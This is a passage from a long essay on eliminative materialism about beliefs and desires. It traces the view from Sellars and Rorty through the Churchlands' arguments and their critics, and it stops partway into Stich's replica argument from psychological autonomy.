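# Eliminative materialism about beliefs and desires, and the retreat from it

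## Beliefs, folk psychology and what it means to eliminate a theory's objects

Eliminative materialism is the view in the philosophy of mind that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily attribute to one another do not exist. Its best-known version concerns beliefs and desires, and "eliminativism" here means that version. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires are posits, things a theory assumes in order to explain something else. They think the theory that posits them, our everyday understanding of the mind, is so badly wrong that we should reject its posits, as we rejected demons. Taken strictly, the view implies that nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. It still allows that something goes on in people's heads, which eliminativists expect neuroscience to describe in terms that leave no place for beliefs.

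The philosophers Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and Stephen Stich argued for eliminative materialism between the late 1970s and 1990. Stich then withdrew his argument, for reasons that had more to do with how words refer to things than with how minds work.

### Beliefs, desires and the prediction of behaviour

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. A friend who knows this will effortlessly predict that Jay will stay away. The prediction relies on Jay's desire to avoid Sally and his belief that she will be at the party. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Each is an attitude, such as believing, wanting, hoping or fearing, directed at something that a "that" clause can express, as when Galileo believes that the earth moves.

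The clause gives the state's content, which is what the state is about and what would make it true or satisfied. Galileo's belief is true if the earth moves. A desire can be satisfied or unsatisfied, but not true or false.

The prediction about Jay relies on the generalisation that if someone wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, then, barring certain conditions, that person will tend to do Y. Here X is avoiding Sally and Y is staying at home. The qualification matters because other desires can compete. Jay may want to see an old friend at the party more than he wants to avoid Sally, just as a thirsty person who knows there is a drink in the fridge may still prefer to stay on the couch.

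The same generalisation also explains actions after the fact. If we ask someone why they went to the fridge, they will cite their thirst and a belief about what is inside. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe held that such an answer makes sense of the action without naming its cause. Since Donald Davidson's work, most philosophers have held that the reason is also a cause. Eliminativists attack beliefs and desires understood in this way, as inner states that cause behaviour.

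### Common sense as a theory

Folk psychology is the everyday framework that explains and predicts behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. According to the theory-theory, which the philosopher Adam Morton named in 1980, this framework is itself a theory and so could turn out to be false. It has laws, such as one linking wanting X to doing Y, and posits, which nobody observes directly but which explain what people do observe.

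Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, supported this by comparing folk psychology to physics. The phrase "has a mass of n kilograms" becomes a definite description of a body once a number replaces the "n", just as "believes that p" becomes a definite description of a person once a proposition replaces the "p". Physical laws use relations between the numbers. For example, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Folk-psychological laws use logical relations between the propositions. Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. Someone who fears that p wants not-p to be the case. Churchland thought the only structural difference was that physics uses numbers where folk psychology uses propositions.

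People can state very few of these laws when asked, even though they use the theory all day. Theory-theorists explain this by saying that the knowledge is tacit, like a fluent speaker's knowledge of grammatical rules that linguists struggle to write down. Other philosophers reject the theory-theory altogether, most prominently those who think we understand other people by simulating them.

The idea that talk of thoughts works like a theory goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects and overt behaviour, including speech, but had no words for thoughts. They notice that people often act intelligently without speaking. A genius among them, Jones, explains this by proposing that utterances are the last stage of a process that begins with inner episodes, which he models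 on speech. On his theory, when a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and then eats, his hunger and an inner counterpart of the sentence cause the eating, not the sounds. Because the inner episodes are modelled on speech, they are about things, as speech is. Jones does not extend the analogy to a hidden tongue or inner sound.

Jones calls these episodes thoughts. He does not know what they consist of, and Sellars allowed that they might turn out to be events in the cerebral cortex.

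Jones then teaches the theory to his compatriots, who begin to apply it to themselves. At first, a man called Dick says "I am thinking that p" from the same behavioural evidence an onlooker would use. Jones applauds when the evidence supports the statement and frowns when it does not, and in time Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without watching his own behaviour. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged that no other piece of philosophical science fiction in that half-century had affected epistemology and the philosophy of mind so much.

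The story shows how inner reports could feel immediate and still depend on a theory that someone once had to invent. Its author called it a myth, so it is no evidence about how people really came to speak of thoughts. Churchland concluded that if introspection is a trained habit of applying a theory to oneself, then a person's certainty of having beliefs is only as well founded as the theory. He compared it to the certainty of people in antiquity who thought they could see the starry sphere turn once a day.

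Sellars himself thought the framework was correct. He also warned that it would be "most misleading" to call concepts of thinking theoretical concepts, because people had since come to use them in direct reports. Eliminativists kept the comparison with theoretical concepts but left out this warning.

Eliminativists may not need to treat folk psychology as a theory. William Ramsey points out in *Eliminative Materialism*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that the view requires only a weaker assumption, that people have a concept of belief which assigns certain properties to beliefs, such as causing behaviour and having content. If nothing has those properties, the existence of beliefs is in doubt whether or not the concept belongs to a theory. In practice, though, eliminativists have argued from the theory-theory and taken their examples from the history of science.

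### How theories lose their objects

As physicists came to understand electromagnetic radiation, they gave up much of their older account of light. They concluded that light is a form of electromagnetic radiation, not that it doesn't exist. By contrast, people once explained bizarre behaviour by demonic possession, but modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit, so we say that demons have never existed.

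In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt named these two outcomes. A theory's ontology is its inventory of what exists. In an ontologically conservative change, the new theory keeps the old posits or reduces them to something else, often with heavy revision. In an ontologically radical change, the new theory discards the old posits as unreal. Besides demons, the standard radical cases are phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off, and caloric, a fluid that physicists once took heat to be.

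A change of theory can eliminate some of the old theory's objects and keep others. Ancient and medieval astronomers taught that crystal spheres carried the planets around a motionless earth. Their successors rejected the spheres but kept the planets, although they changed their minds about what planets are, how they move and what they move around. Similarly, when physicists revised the theory of heat, they abandoned caloric but kept temperature, which they came to explain in terms of the motion of molecules.

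These cases show why a theory can be false even though its objects are real. Old accounts of light and the planets were also false, in some respects wildly so. Ancient stargazers had almost no true beliefs about the nature of the stars, but they were still looking at and talking about the stars. To get from "folk psychology is false" to "there are no beliefs", one has to show that beliefs are more like demons than like light. Demons were rejected because nothing in later theories was even roughly like them, and eliminativists predict that a finished science of the brain will contain nothing even roughly like a belief.

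Churchland used the same contrast to sort the main positions on mind and body by what each predicts will happen to folk psychology. Identity theorists expect a smooth reduction, in which beliefs turn out to be brain states, as light turned out to be radiation. Dualists expect no reduction, because they think mental states are not physical. Functionalists expect none either, because they think folk psychology describes an abstract organisation that brains and quite different materials could equally well have. All three accept that beliefs exist. Eliminative materialists agree with dualists that no one will ever identify beliefs with brain states, but their reason is that beliefs do not exist.

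### The forerunners and their indecision

Materialists took a long time to state the radical option clearly. Broad, in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), listed seventeen possible theories of how mind and matter are related. In one of them, which he called Pure Materialism, mentality is a "delusive characteristic", one that seems to belong to some things but in fact belongs to nothing. Broad rejected this theory in a few lines, arguing that if mentality only seems to belong to things, then someone is misperceiving or misjudging, and a misjudgement is already a mental event. Critics raised a version of this objection against Churchland some sixty years later.

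The view returned in the 1960s in a less definite form. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine asked of mental states: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" The question suggests elimination, but Quine held that when a physicalist replaces talk of pain with talk of bodily states, there is no real distinction between repudiating pain and explaining what it is. Paul Feyerabend favoured elimination more clearly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1963 that we ordinarily conceive of mental processes as non-physical, so any form of physicalism implies that there are no mental processes as common sense understands them.

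The most discussed version was Rorty's "disappearance form" of the identity theory, set out in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). He imagined a tribe that blames each kind of illness on a different demon. A blue one with a long nose accompanies epileptics and a fat red one attends pneumonia, and the witch-doctors see them after eating sacred mushrooms. A clever witch-doctor could accept everything modern medicine has found and keep the demons by saying that germs cause disease only when a demon is also present. Rorty thought we could reply only that the account is simpler without demons, and that this is an excellent reason to say there are none. Future science might treat sensations in the same way. People who now say "I'm in pain" could learn to report the firing of certain nerve fibres instead, without losing any ability to describe or predict.

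But tables would pass the same test. In principle we could stop speaking of tables and speak only of clouds of molecules, but no one concludes from this that there are no tables. Rorty replied that giving up the word "table" would be monstrously inconvenient, while giving up "demon" is easy. He also conceded that only a "fanatical materialist" would put up with the inconvenience of giving up talk of sensations. By his own standard, then, sensations are like tables rather than demons. Yet he said he wanted to impugn their existence, and in the same article he said that what people call sensations are "nothing but" brain processes.

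James Cornman, one of Rorty's critics, named the position "eliminative materialism" in 1968. He read Rorty as holding that words for sensations denote brain states, roughly as talk of Zeus's thunderbolts might denote electrical discharges. On that reading, it is hard to see what the theory eliminates.

In *What is eliminative materialism?*, Lycan and Pappas (1972) pressed the point by separating three claims. Reductive materialists say that there are sensations and that they are brain processes. Strong eliminative materialists say that the word "sensation" denotes nothing, just as "unicorn" denotes nothing. Rorty's "weak" version is meant to be a middle position, on which the word denotes brain processes rather than sensations. Lycan and Pappas doubted that any such position exists. Besides the trouble with tables, they noticed that Rorty did not want to attribute any empirically false beliefs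 to people who report sensations. But if there are no sensations, then everyone who sincerely reported one was wrong, in the way that believers in caloric were wrong. A materialist who won't accept that result is a reductive materialist using unusual terms. The argument seems decisive, and two years later Savitt's distinction between conservative and radical change gave philosophers a convenient way to state the choice, with only those who predict a radical change counting as eliminating anything.

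### From sensations to beliefs

Rorty confined his thesis to sensations. In a footnote he set thoughts aside, because including them would raise "a host of separate problems" about meaning and about what thoughts are directed at. By 1981 Churchland thought the obstacles posed by sensation and raw feeling were dissolving, and he turned to the states Rorty had left out. Lycan later described the newer doctrine as materialism plus the claim that no creature has ever had a belief, desire, intention, hope or wish. Philosophers still disagree about what an eliminative materialist must accept. In 2026 Tümkaya argued that the history of the idea and its primary texts do not support the core commitments that Ramsey ascribes to it.

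The argument itself has a simple form, which Stich set out in 1996, by then as a critic:

1. Beliefs, desires and the other propositional attitudes are posits of a theory, folk psychology.
2. Folk psychology is a seriously defective theory.
3. Therefore propositional attitudes do not exist.

Stich had come to think that the conclusion does not follow without a further premise about how theoretical words get their reference. Around 1980, he and the Churchlands mostly worked on the second line, and on what a theory of the mind would have to explain to be a good one.

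## 1979–1986: The Churchlands argue that folk psychology is a failing theory

Paul Churchland set out much of his case in a 1979 book, *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind*, and gave it its best-known form in his 1981 article. Patricia Churchland, his wife and frequent co-author, reached a similar view through neuroscience and published it at length in 1986. Both argued from folk psychology's record, and neither claimed to have refuted it. They thought nobody would trust a less familiar theory's account of what exists if it explained so little, improved so slowly and fitted so badly with the neighbouring sciences.

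### Laws that relate propositions

Churchland set out his comparison between folk psychology and physics in logical notation. In these three examples, ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "if ... then":

- Motion: ∀x ∀f ∀m [(x has a mass of m and x suffers a net force of f) → x accelerates at f/m]
- Hope: ∀x ∀p [(x hopes that p and x discovers that p) → x is pleased that p]
- Desire: ∀x ∀p ∀q [(x desires that p, and x believes that if q then p, and x is able to bring it about that q) → x brings it about that q]

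The law of motion implies that a 2-kilogram body under a net force of 6 newtons accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. If p is "the room is warm" and q is "the window is shut", the law of desire implies that someone who wants the room to be warm, believes that it will be warm if the window is shut, and is able to shut the window will shut it. Churchland added the usual exception for conflicting desires and another for preferred strategies, since the person may prefer to light a fire. Physicists make exceptions too, as with the classical gas law, which gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and quantity only when the pressure and density are not very high.

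Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, held that folk psychology is not this kind of theory, because it describes how a rational person ought to think. People who fall short of it would then no more refute it than bad chess players refute the rules of good play. Churchland answered that logical relations between propositions are as much a matter of fact as arithmetical relations between numbers. We happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not all of them. For example, folk psychology includes the law that someone who desires with all his heart that p, and learns that p is false, will be shattered unless he has unusual strength of character, and nobody considers that an ideal.

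Treating beliefs as posits also gave Churchland an answer to the question of how anyone can know that other people have minds. We suppose that other people have beliefs and desires because this explains what they do, so we do not have to generalise from our own case. A Martian with a different psychology could reach the same conclusion about us. But this means that the evidence for beliefs depends entirely on how well the theory performs compared with its rivals.

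### What folk psychology leaves unexplained

Churchland granted that ordinary people predict one another remarkably well, but he objected that their theory leaves much of mental life unexplained. People spend a third of their lives asleep, yet folk psychology doesn't explain what sleep is for. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, creative imagination or differences in intelligence. Nor does it explain how a fielder runs to catch a fly ball, how the brain constructs a three-dimensional image from two flat patterns of light, or how memory finds something relevant almost at once.

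Paul Churchland put the most emphasis on folk psychology's failure to explain learning. Folk psychology treats learning as storing and handling propositional attitudes. But a baby first has to learn how to form and handle them, and that learning can't consist in handling them already. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had proposed a solution in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that infants and animals think in an inborn code structured like a language. Churchland thought this very unlikely. He concluded that folk psychology was at best superficial, and that its failures made it a real possibility that the theory was false but did not yet prove it.

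Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, replied first that Churchland had looked for explanations in the wrong place. Cognitive psychologists have detailed theories of perception, memory and learning, and many of these use concepts recognisably descended from belief, desire and judgement. Their second reply was that he should not have decided in advance what a theory of belief and desire must cover. Early theories of optics were worse because they tried to explain facts that we now assign to the physiology and psychology of vision. In the eighteenth century, chemists expected one theory to explain both how metals form compounds and why they are shiny, and critics of Antoine Lavoisier complained that he explained only the compounds.

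Patricia Kitcher had defended folk psychology on similar grounds in *In Defense of Intentional Psychology* (1984). She held that an incomplete theory need not be false, and that scientific psychologists had built on folk concepts instead of discarding them.

These replies answer most of the items on Churchland's list. Nobody catches a ball by consulting their beliefs about its trajectory, or thinks that they do, so it is no flaw in folk psychology that it doesn't explain this skill. Learning is a harder case, because coming to believe something is a kind of learning and so falls within folk psychology's subject. But Churchland's argument shows only that some learning happens without beliefs. An adult could have beliefs even if they acquired the capacity for them without using beliefs.

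### Twenty-five centuries without progress

People once used folk psychology to explain much more than they do now. They meant it literally when they called the wind angry, the moon jealous or the river generous, since they made sacrifices to change these moods. Over the past two or three thousand years they gave up such explanations for everything except the higher animals. Churchland described this history as one of "retreat, infertility, and decadence". He thought that even where the theory still applies, we explain people's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. He considered it a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos for one whose followers stop making new discoveries with it and only patch it up.

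Folk psychology's retreat from explaining nature is weak evidence against beliefs in people. When people stopped explaining storms by anger, they learned that storms do not get angry, which leaves open whether people do. Jackson and Pettit (1990) make a related point in *In defence of folk psychology*. Folk psychology is radically mistaken about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires and so does not satisfy the theory, but this gives us no reason to doubt that people satisfy it.

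Horgan and Woodward questioned the claim that folk psychology has stagnated. Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries probably explained behaviour more often by lasting character traits, while people in the twentieth century more often appealed to the situation someone was in. They suggested comparing Jane Austen's novels with John Barth's. People have also become readier to explain actions by unconscious beliefs and motives. Psychologists whose theories use belief-like and desire-like states have also made surprising predictions that experiments confirmed.

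They also doubted that progress was the right test. Someone who wonders why a friend is late wants to explain one event, as a detective or historian does, not to discover new laws. People have judged for millennia that a rock's impact shattered a pot or that a camel died for lack of water. Such judgements have hardly improved in a thousand years, but they are still true.

The comparison is fair for the judgements, but it gives less support to the existence of the states that folk psychology posits. A person can see the rock and the pot, but by the theory-theorists' own account, nobody sees a belief in someone else's head. Many correct predictions therefore leave open whether beliefs or something else produced the behaviour. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the positions of the planets quite well even though they were wrong about the crystal spheres.

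Churchland drew a more general argument from history in his textbook *Matter and Consciousness*, first published in 1984. Our ancestors' folk theories of motion, the heavens, fire and life all turned out to be badly wrong. Churchland thought that conscious intelligence was a harder subject than any of these, so it would be a miracle if our first theory of it were right.

This is a reasonable argument for expecting errors in folk psychology, but a much weaker one for denying that beliefs exist. Fire, the stars and living creatures all exist, although the folk theories of them were wrong. Scientists mostly eliminated the hidden things those theories had added, such as phlogiston and vital spirits, so the case against beliefs depends on whether they are more like fire or more like phlogiston. Horgan and Woodward's examples of pots and camels also show that Churchland had chosen his sample from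 the folk theories that failed.

In the same book he argued that eliminativism was the more likely view even before considering the evidence, because there are vastly more ways for a successful neuroscience to differ from folk psychology than to mirror it. But counting these possibilities does not show that they are equally likely, and the predictive success that Churchland granted is some evidence that folk psychology has got part of the structure right. The argument also does not affect most functionalists, who never expected neuroscience to mirror folk psychology.

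### Poor fit with neuroscience, and the defence of alchemy

Churchland thought folk psychology's worst failing was its poor fit with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together give a coherent, though far from complete, account of human beings, and beliefs and desires have no part in it. Churchland compared folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

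Paul Churchland had explained in 1979 what a good fit between an old theory and a new one would be. In an ideal reduction, scientists pair each term of the old theory with an expression in the new one, and can then derive the old theory's main laws, translated this way, from the new theory. Physicists came close to this when they paired the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules and derived the gas law from the molecules' motion. Churchland saw no prospect of pairing "believes that p" with anything in neuroscience.

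Horgan and Woodward agreed with Churchland that a theory at least twenty-five centuries old was unlikely to map term by term onto twentieth-century science, but they denied that this made it false. Donald Davidson had defended the view since 1970 that every particular mental event is a particular brain event, but that no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. On this view, Jay's belief that Sally will be at the party may be one kind of neural event in Jay, and the same belief may be a different kind in his friend. Both beliefs would be real and could cause behaviour, although no neuroscientist could write a general rule for finding that belief in a brain. Horgan and Woodward found it very odd that Churchland never mentioned such an influential position.

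They were right that the inference from "irreducible" to "false" is invalid. But Churchland had been more cautious than they suggested. He said that a successful reduction could not be ruled out and that, for the moment, the facts required only that people take elimination seriously. He had also already given an answer to this type of defence, although he aimed it at functionalists.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, not its material. The role consists of what produces the state, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, as long as something in the brain plays that role, no discovery about neurons could show that there are no beliefs.

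Churchland replied with a parody. Alchemists explained the properties of substances by four spirits, which they named mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury was supposed to make metals shiny and allow them to melt. Chemists dropped the spirits after Lavoisier and John Dalton, but Churchland imagines a clever alchemist who defends them by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" is really a functional state. A thing is in that state if it reflects light, liquefies when heated and combines with other matter in the same state, whichever atoms it contains. The alchemist concludes that chemists cannot refute alchemy by studying atoms, because alchemy describes its own level of organisation.

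A defender of phlogiston could say much the same. Churchland concluded that the manoeuvre can protect almost any theory, however bad, and called it a "smokescreen for the preservation of error and confusion". Davidson's version would protect alchemy just as well, since an alchemist could say that each case of ensoulment is identical to some particular arrangement of atoms.

Churchland extended the parallel to computers. Alchemists had tried to make gold by reproducing its surface properties, and he suspected that artificial intelligence researchers were making the same mistake with intelligence. He still expected real artificial intelligence eventually, just as physicists had learned to make minute amounts of real gold. He also accepted that the mind might be a matter of abstract organisation, and denied only that folk psychology describes that organisation correctly.

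The parody shows that calling a theory "functional" is not enough to defend it. It does not show that the case for beliefs is as weak as the case for the spirit of mercury, because folk psychology has a better record than alchemy. Alchemists got little guidance from their theory, and by Churchland's own account they owed what success they had to craft knowledge passed from master to apprentice. We use folk psychology many times a day to predict how people will behave in situations that no one has met before. Jackson and Pettit argued that because folk psychology is a purely functional theory, the evidence that it is true of us is especially strong. That seems right if the theory concerns only functional roles. If it also implies something about how the brain fills those roles, for instance that each belief is a separate inner state, then predicting behaviour well is not enough to show that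 the theory is true.

### Three sketches of life without belief talk

People resist eliminativism partly because they can't imagine doing without beliefs. Churchland offered three pieces of speculation to loosen that resistance.

In the most conservative scenario, neuroscientists discover that a person's cognitive state at any moment is a set of complicated shapes in an abstract space of four or five dimensions. Laws govern how these shapes move and change. When a person asserts a sentence, the language areas of the brain have projected one of the shapes onto a single dimension, much as a solid object casts a flat shadow. The sentence leaves out most of the information in the shape. A theory that models mental states on sentences, as folk psychology does, would therefore work tolerably well but be wrong about what is in the head.

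In another, scientists find that the brain can handle structures much more complex than those of natural language, and they design a new system of communication that uses them. Churchland called its strings "übersatzen". They are neither true nor false, and nothing like logical entailment holds between them. Within two generations everyone uses the system, and talk of believing that p disappears along with the sentences that could replace "p".

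Churchland's strangest sketch starts from the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. If each fibre can be in either of two states each second, the bundle carries at least 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. Churchland imagined surgeons fitting people with transmitters that would link one brain to another as the bundle links the two halves, with some 400,000 times the capacity of speech. He suggested that hockey teams and ballet companies would benefit, and that libraries would hold recordings of neural activity instead of books.

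Only the sketch with the shapes describes people discovering that beliefs never existed, though Churchland counted all three as eliminations. In the other two, people stop talking about beliefs because they have found a better alternative, which is compatible with their ancestors having had beliefs. Rorty's tables raised the same difficulty, since a way of talking can go out of use without having been false. Churchland admitted that the sketches had no actual substance. He closed the article with a parody about vital spirits, answering critics who called eliminativism self-refuting.

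### Patricia Churchland's case against sentences in the head

Patricia Churchland (1986), in *Neurophilosophy*, credited her husband with pointing her towards the neurosciences and described him as "robustly skeptical of folk psychology". She had criticised Fodor's account of language learning in 1978 and developed her own view in further work in 1980. *Neurophilosophy* was a turning point for philosophers, most of whom had assumed that details of the brain could not matter to a theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, the book placed its philosophy between a five-chapter introduction to neuroscience and a long chapter on three theories of brain function.

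Her main target was a narrower theory than folk psychology, proposed by Fodor and others. It held that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner code stored in the brain, and that to think is to derive new sentences from old ones by rules, as a computer program does. She called this approach sententialism and thought it had grown directly out of folk psychology, which identifies beliefs by the sentences in their "that" clauses. She raised three problems for sententialism.

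Patricia Churchland's "infralinguistic catastrophe" concerns creatures without language. Babies, chimpanzees and octopuses behave intelligently. If thinking consists of sentences, as sententialists claim, then either these creatures have an inner language, for which she saw no evidence, or they think in a completely different way from adult humans. The latter would mean that a new kind of thinking appeared suddenly in evolution and appears again in each child's development. Paul Churchland had similarly argued in 1979 that if a baby's thinking does not consist of sentences, and adult thinking develops continuously out of it, then sentences cannot be among the basic elements of adult thinking either.

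She also asked how a brain could store everything a person believes. Someone who knows that Paris is less than 1,000 kilometres from London will agree at once that it is less than 1,001 kilometres away, less than 1,002, and so on without end, but no brain can store an endless list. Even if the brain stored only a small core of sentences and worked out the rest when needed, it would need a mechanism to select the relevant sentences, as Dennett had pointed out. If that mechanism relied on stored sentences about what is relevant, it would need another mechanism to search them.

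Patricia Churchland used a story of Dennett's to show how hard it is to find relevant knowledge quickly. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the trolley with the battery on it, but fails to infer that the bomb, which is on the same trolley, will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. This robot has just established that moving the trolley won't change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, instructed to ignore irrelevant consequences, stays outside the room because it is occupied with identifying thousands of consequences to ignore. People deal with such situations in seconds, so Churchland concluded that they don't do it by searching through stored sentences.

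*Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), which Patricia Churchland wrote with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, presents some of the physiological evidence. A person can recognise something by sight in about half a second. Neurons pass signals slowly, taking about 5 milliseconds per step, so there is time for only about 100 steps in sequence. A conventional computer program could do very little in 100 steps. The brain must therefore do a great deal in parallel. Its wiring also suggests this, since a single Purkinje cell, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, may receive 80,000 connections. Brains also seem to store information in the same connections that process it, whereas a digital computer keeps each item at its own address. Brain damage tends to blur memories instead of deleting them one by one.

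Kitcher replied in 1996 that sententialists knew about these problems and were working on them. She said they claimed only that the best models of higher mental life use inner states whose parts combine somewhat as words do, not that babies talk to themselves. The 100-step limit also rules out less than it seems to, because a brain could process many sentence-like structures at once.

The objection to sententialism is also hard to extend to folk psychology, because people say that a dog thinks its dinner is ready, or that a baby wants its bottle, without meaning that either has a sentence in its head. If such remarks are ever true, some beliefs and desires are not sentence-like, and the infralinguistic catastrophe is a problem for Fodor's theory of belief but not for the view that beliefs exist.

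Patricia Churchland expected theories of mind and brain to evolve together. Psychologists describe what the brain accomplishes, so neuroscientists know what to look for. When neuroscientists find out how the brain does it, psychologists may have to revise their description. She regarded folk psychology as the starting point of this process and expected researchers to revise it gradually until little of it remained. Unlike her husband, she spoke of reducing psychology to neuroscience, but she meant the psychology that would exist after these revisions, so they disagreed only slightly.

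Co-evolution does not by itself favour elimination, however. Churchland and Sejnowski's examples of concepts that changed in this way include caloric, which scientists gave up, and the gene, which they revised heavily but kept.

### Representation as a position in a space

Churchland and Sejnowski proposed that the brain represents things with patterns of activity across many neurons rather than with sentences. One can treat each pattern as a position in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

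Suppose that three neurons fire at 60, 10 and 40 spikes a second when someone sees a cat, at 55, 15 and 45 for a dog, and at 5, 80 and 20 for a teapot. Each set of three numbers gives a point in three-dimensional space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from cat to dog is √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7, and the distance from cat to teapot is √(55² + 70² + 20²), or about 91. The two animals are close together and the teapot is far away, so distance in the space serves as a measure of similarity.

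A fourth neuron receives signals from these three. It adds half of the first rate and half of the third, subtracts half of the second, and fires at the resulting rate if it is above zero. For the cat it fires at 30 + 20 − 5 = 45 spikes a second, and for the dog at 42.5. For the teapot the sum is −27.5, so it does not fire. The fourth neuron responds to animals but not to teapots, although nothing in the system resembles the sentence "cats are animals" or a rule for applying it. On this view, thinking consists of turning one pattern of activity into another through the connections between neurons.

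Sejnowski had a real example in NETtalk, an artificial network that learned to convert English text into speech sounds. It had 80 units between its input and its output, so each pattern of activity across these units was a point in 80-dimensional space. Churchland and Sejnowski described how researchers calculated the average pattern for each of 79 letter-sound pairings, such as "c" pronounced like "k". The points for all the vowel sounds clustered together, although nobody had programmed the network to separate vowels from consonants.

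They compared sententialists to early embryologists who thought a sperm must contain a tiny human being because they could not see how else it could produce a structured baby. The embryologists were right that the structure comes from somewhere, but it comes from DNA, which looks nothing like a baby. Similarly, whatever in the brain enables us to speak and reason need not look like speech or reasoning.

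The comparison is a good one, and it still treats brain states as having content. The point at 60, 10 and 40 is about cats, and it can be wrong, as when a badly lit teapot produces the same rates. Churchland and Sejnowski did not deny this, and they expected neurobiologists to explain how brain states come to be about things. So the proposal replaces sentences with something else that has content, which leaves open whether something of that kind could be a belief.

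### Belief at another level

Dennett and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn both denied that one should expect to find beliefs by examining neurons, but for different reasons. Pylyshyn, a sententialist, compared the mind to a program, which can run on machines with very different circuits. An engineer who examined only the circuits would miss what the machines have in common. Pylyshyn thought that a description of neurons similarly leaves out something shared by people with the same belief.

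Dennett did not think the brain contained sentences, or that beliefs required them. He compared beliefs to the components in a parallelogram of forces. An engineer may divide a single diagonal push into upward and sideways parts to calculate its effect, without supposing that there are two separate pushes. Dennett thought beliefs were similarly useful for calculating what someone will do. Horgan and Woodward thought this conceded too much, because a component introduced for a calculation does not cause anything. When we say that Jay stayed at home because he believed Sally would be at the party, we mean that the belief helped cause him to stay.

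Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski accepted part of Pylyshyn's point. They did not expect to explain thought directly in terms of single neurons, and they listed many levels between molecules and behaviour, including circuits, networks and whole brain systems. But they denied that this makes psychology independent of neuroscience. They argued that if researchers can show how a psychological state works in human brains, it does not matter that the same state might work differently in a Martian. What happens at one level also limits what can happen at the next. For example, a sentence-processing program that needs thousands of steps in sequence cannot be running on a brain that has time for only 100.

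This is a good answer to Pylyshyn, whose theory commits him to particular processes inside the head. It has less force against someone who agrees with Dennett that beliefs need not correspond to any one structure there. The philosopher Andy Clark noticed in *Dealing in Futures* that Paul Churchland and Dennett both thought neuroscientists were unlikely to find sentences in the head, or anything else that matched individual beliefs and desires. Unlike Dennett, Churchland was willing to infer from this that there are no beliefs.

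Clark sided with Dennett. We describe protein folding in sentences without supposing that proteins contain sentences, so describing Jay with a sentence does not commit us to a sentence inside him. At most, Clark thought, it commits us to one or more inner states that somehow support what we say about Jay and help cause what he does. Clark was unsure about even that, and suggested that a belief might belong to a whole person without belonging to any part of the brain.

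The Churchlands' argument therefore needs the premise that ordinary talk of beliefs implies a definite structure inside the head, which neuroscientists will fail to find. Neither of them established this premise, and without it they have a strong case against Fodor's sentences but a much weaker one against beliefs. The reply from their critics Horgan and Woodward was also incomplete. It relied on cognitive psychologists to continue the work of folk psychology with concepts recognisably like belief and desire, but Stich, who had studied the same research, thought that the best theories in cognitive psychology would not refer to beliefs at all.

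## 1978–1983: Stich's case against belief in cognitive science

Stephen Stich started from psychology rather than neuroscience. In the 1970s many psychologists explained reasoning and memory as computation. Fodor and others thought this vindicated the common-sense view of the mind, since the computations seemed to involve beliefs and desires. Stich largely accepted the comparison between minds and computers, which the Churchlands distrusted, but drew the opposite conclusion.

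### Replicas and the autonomy principle

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) imagined a technology that could build an atom-for-atom replica of a living person. He held that a theory which explains behaviour should treat the person and the replica alike. Under this principle of psychological autonomy, psychologists may explain behaviour only by properties that a person must share with any replica. These properties must supervene on the person's current, internal physical properties, which means that two people who are the same in those physical properties must also share the properties that explain their behaviour. The principle allows a person's history to explain how they came to be in a psychological state, but not to count as part of that state.

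We already seem to apply the principle to knowledge. If Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, he may know this, or he may merely believe it because he trusted someone who was guessing. He would write the same answer either way, so a psychologist can cite his belief and ignore whether he knows it. Stich described knowledge as a hybrid of an inner state and facts outside the person. He then argued that most beliefs are not purely inner either.

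Stich's argument relied on the premise that two people do not have the same belief if one's belief is true and the other's is false. Stich correctly believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and would say so if asked. A newly made replica of him would say the same, but it has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false and therefore different from Stich's. Under the autonomy principle, a difference between Stich and his replica cannot help to explain what either of them says. So Stich's belief that he has tasted the wine cannot explain why he says he has.

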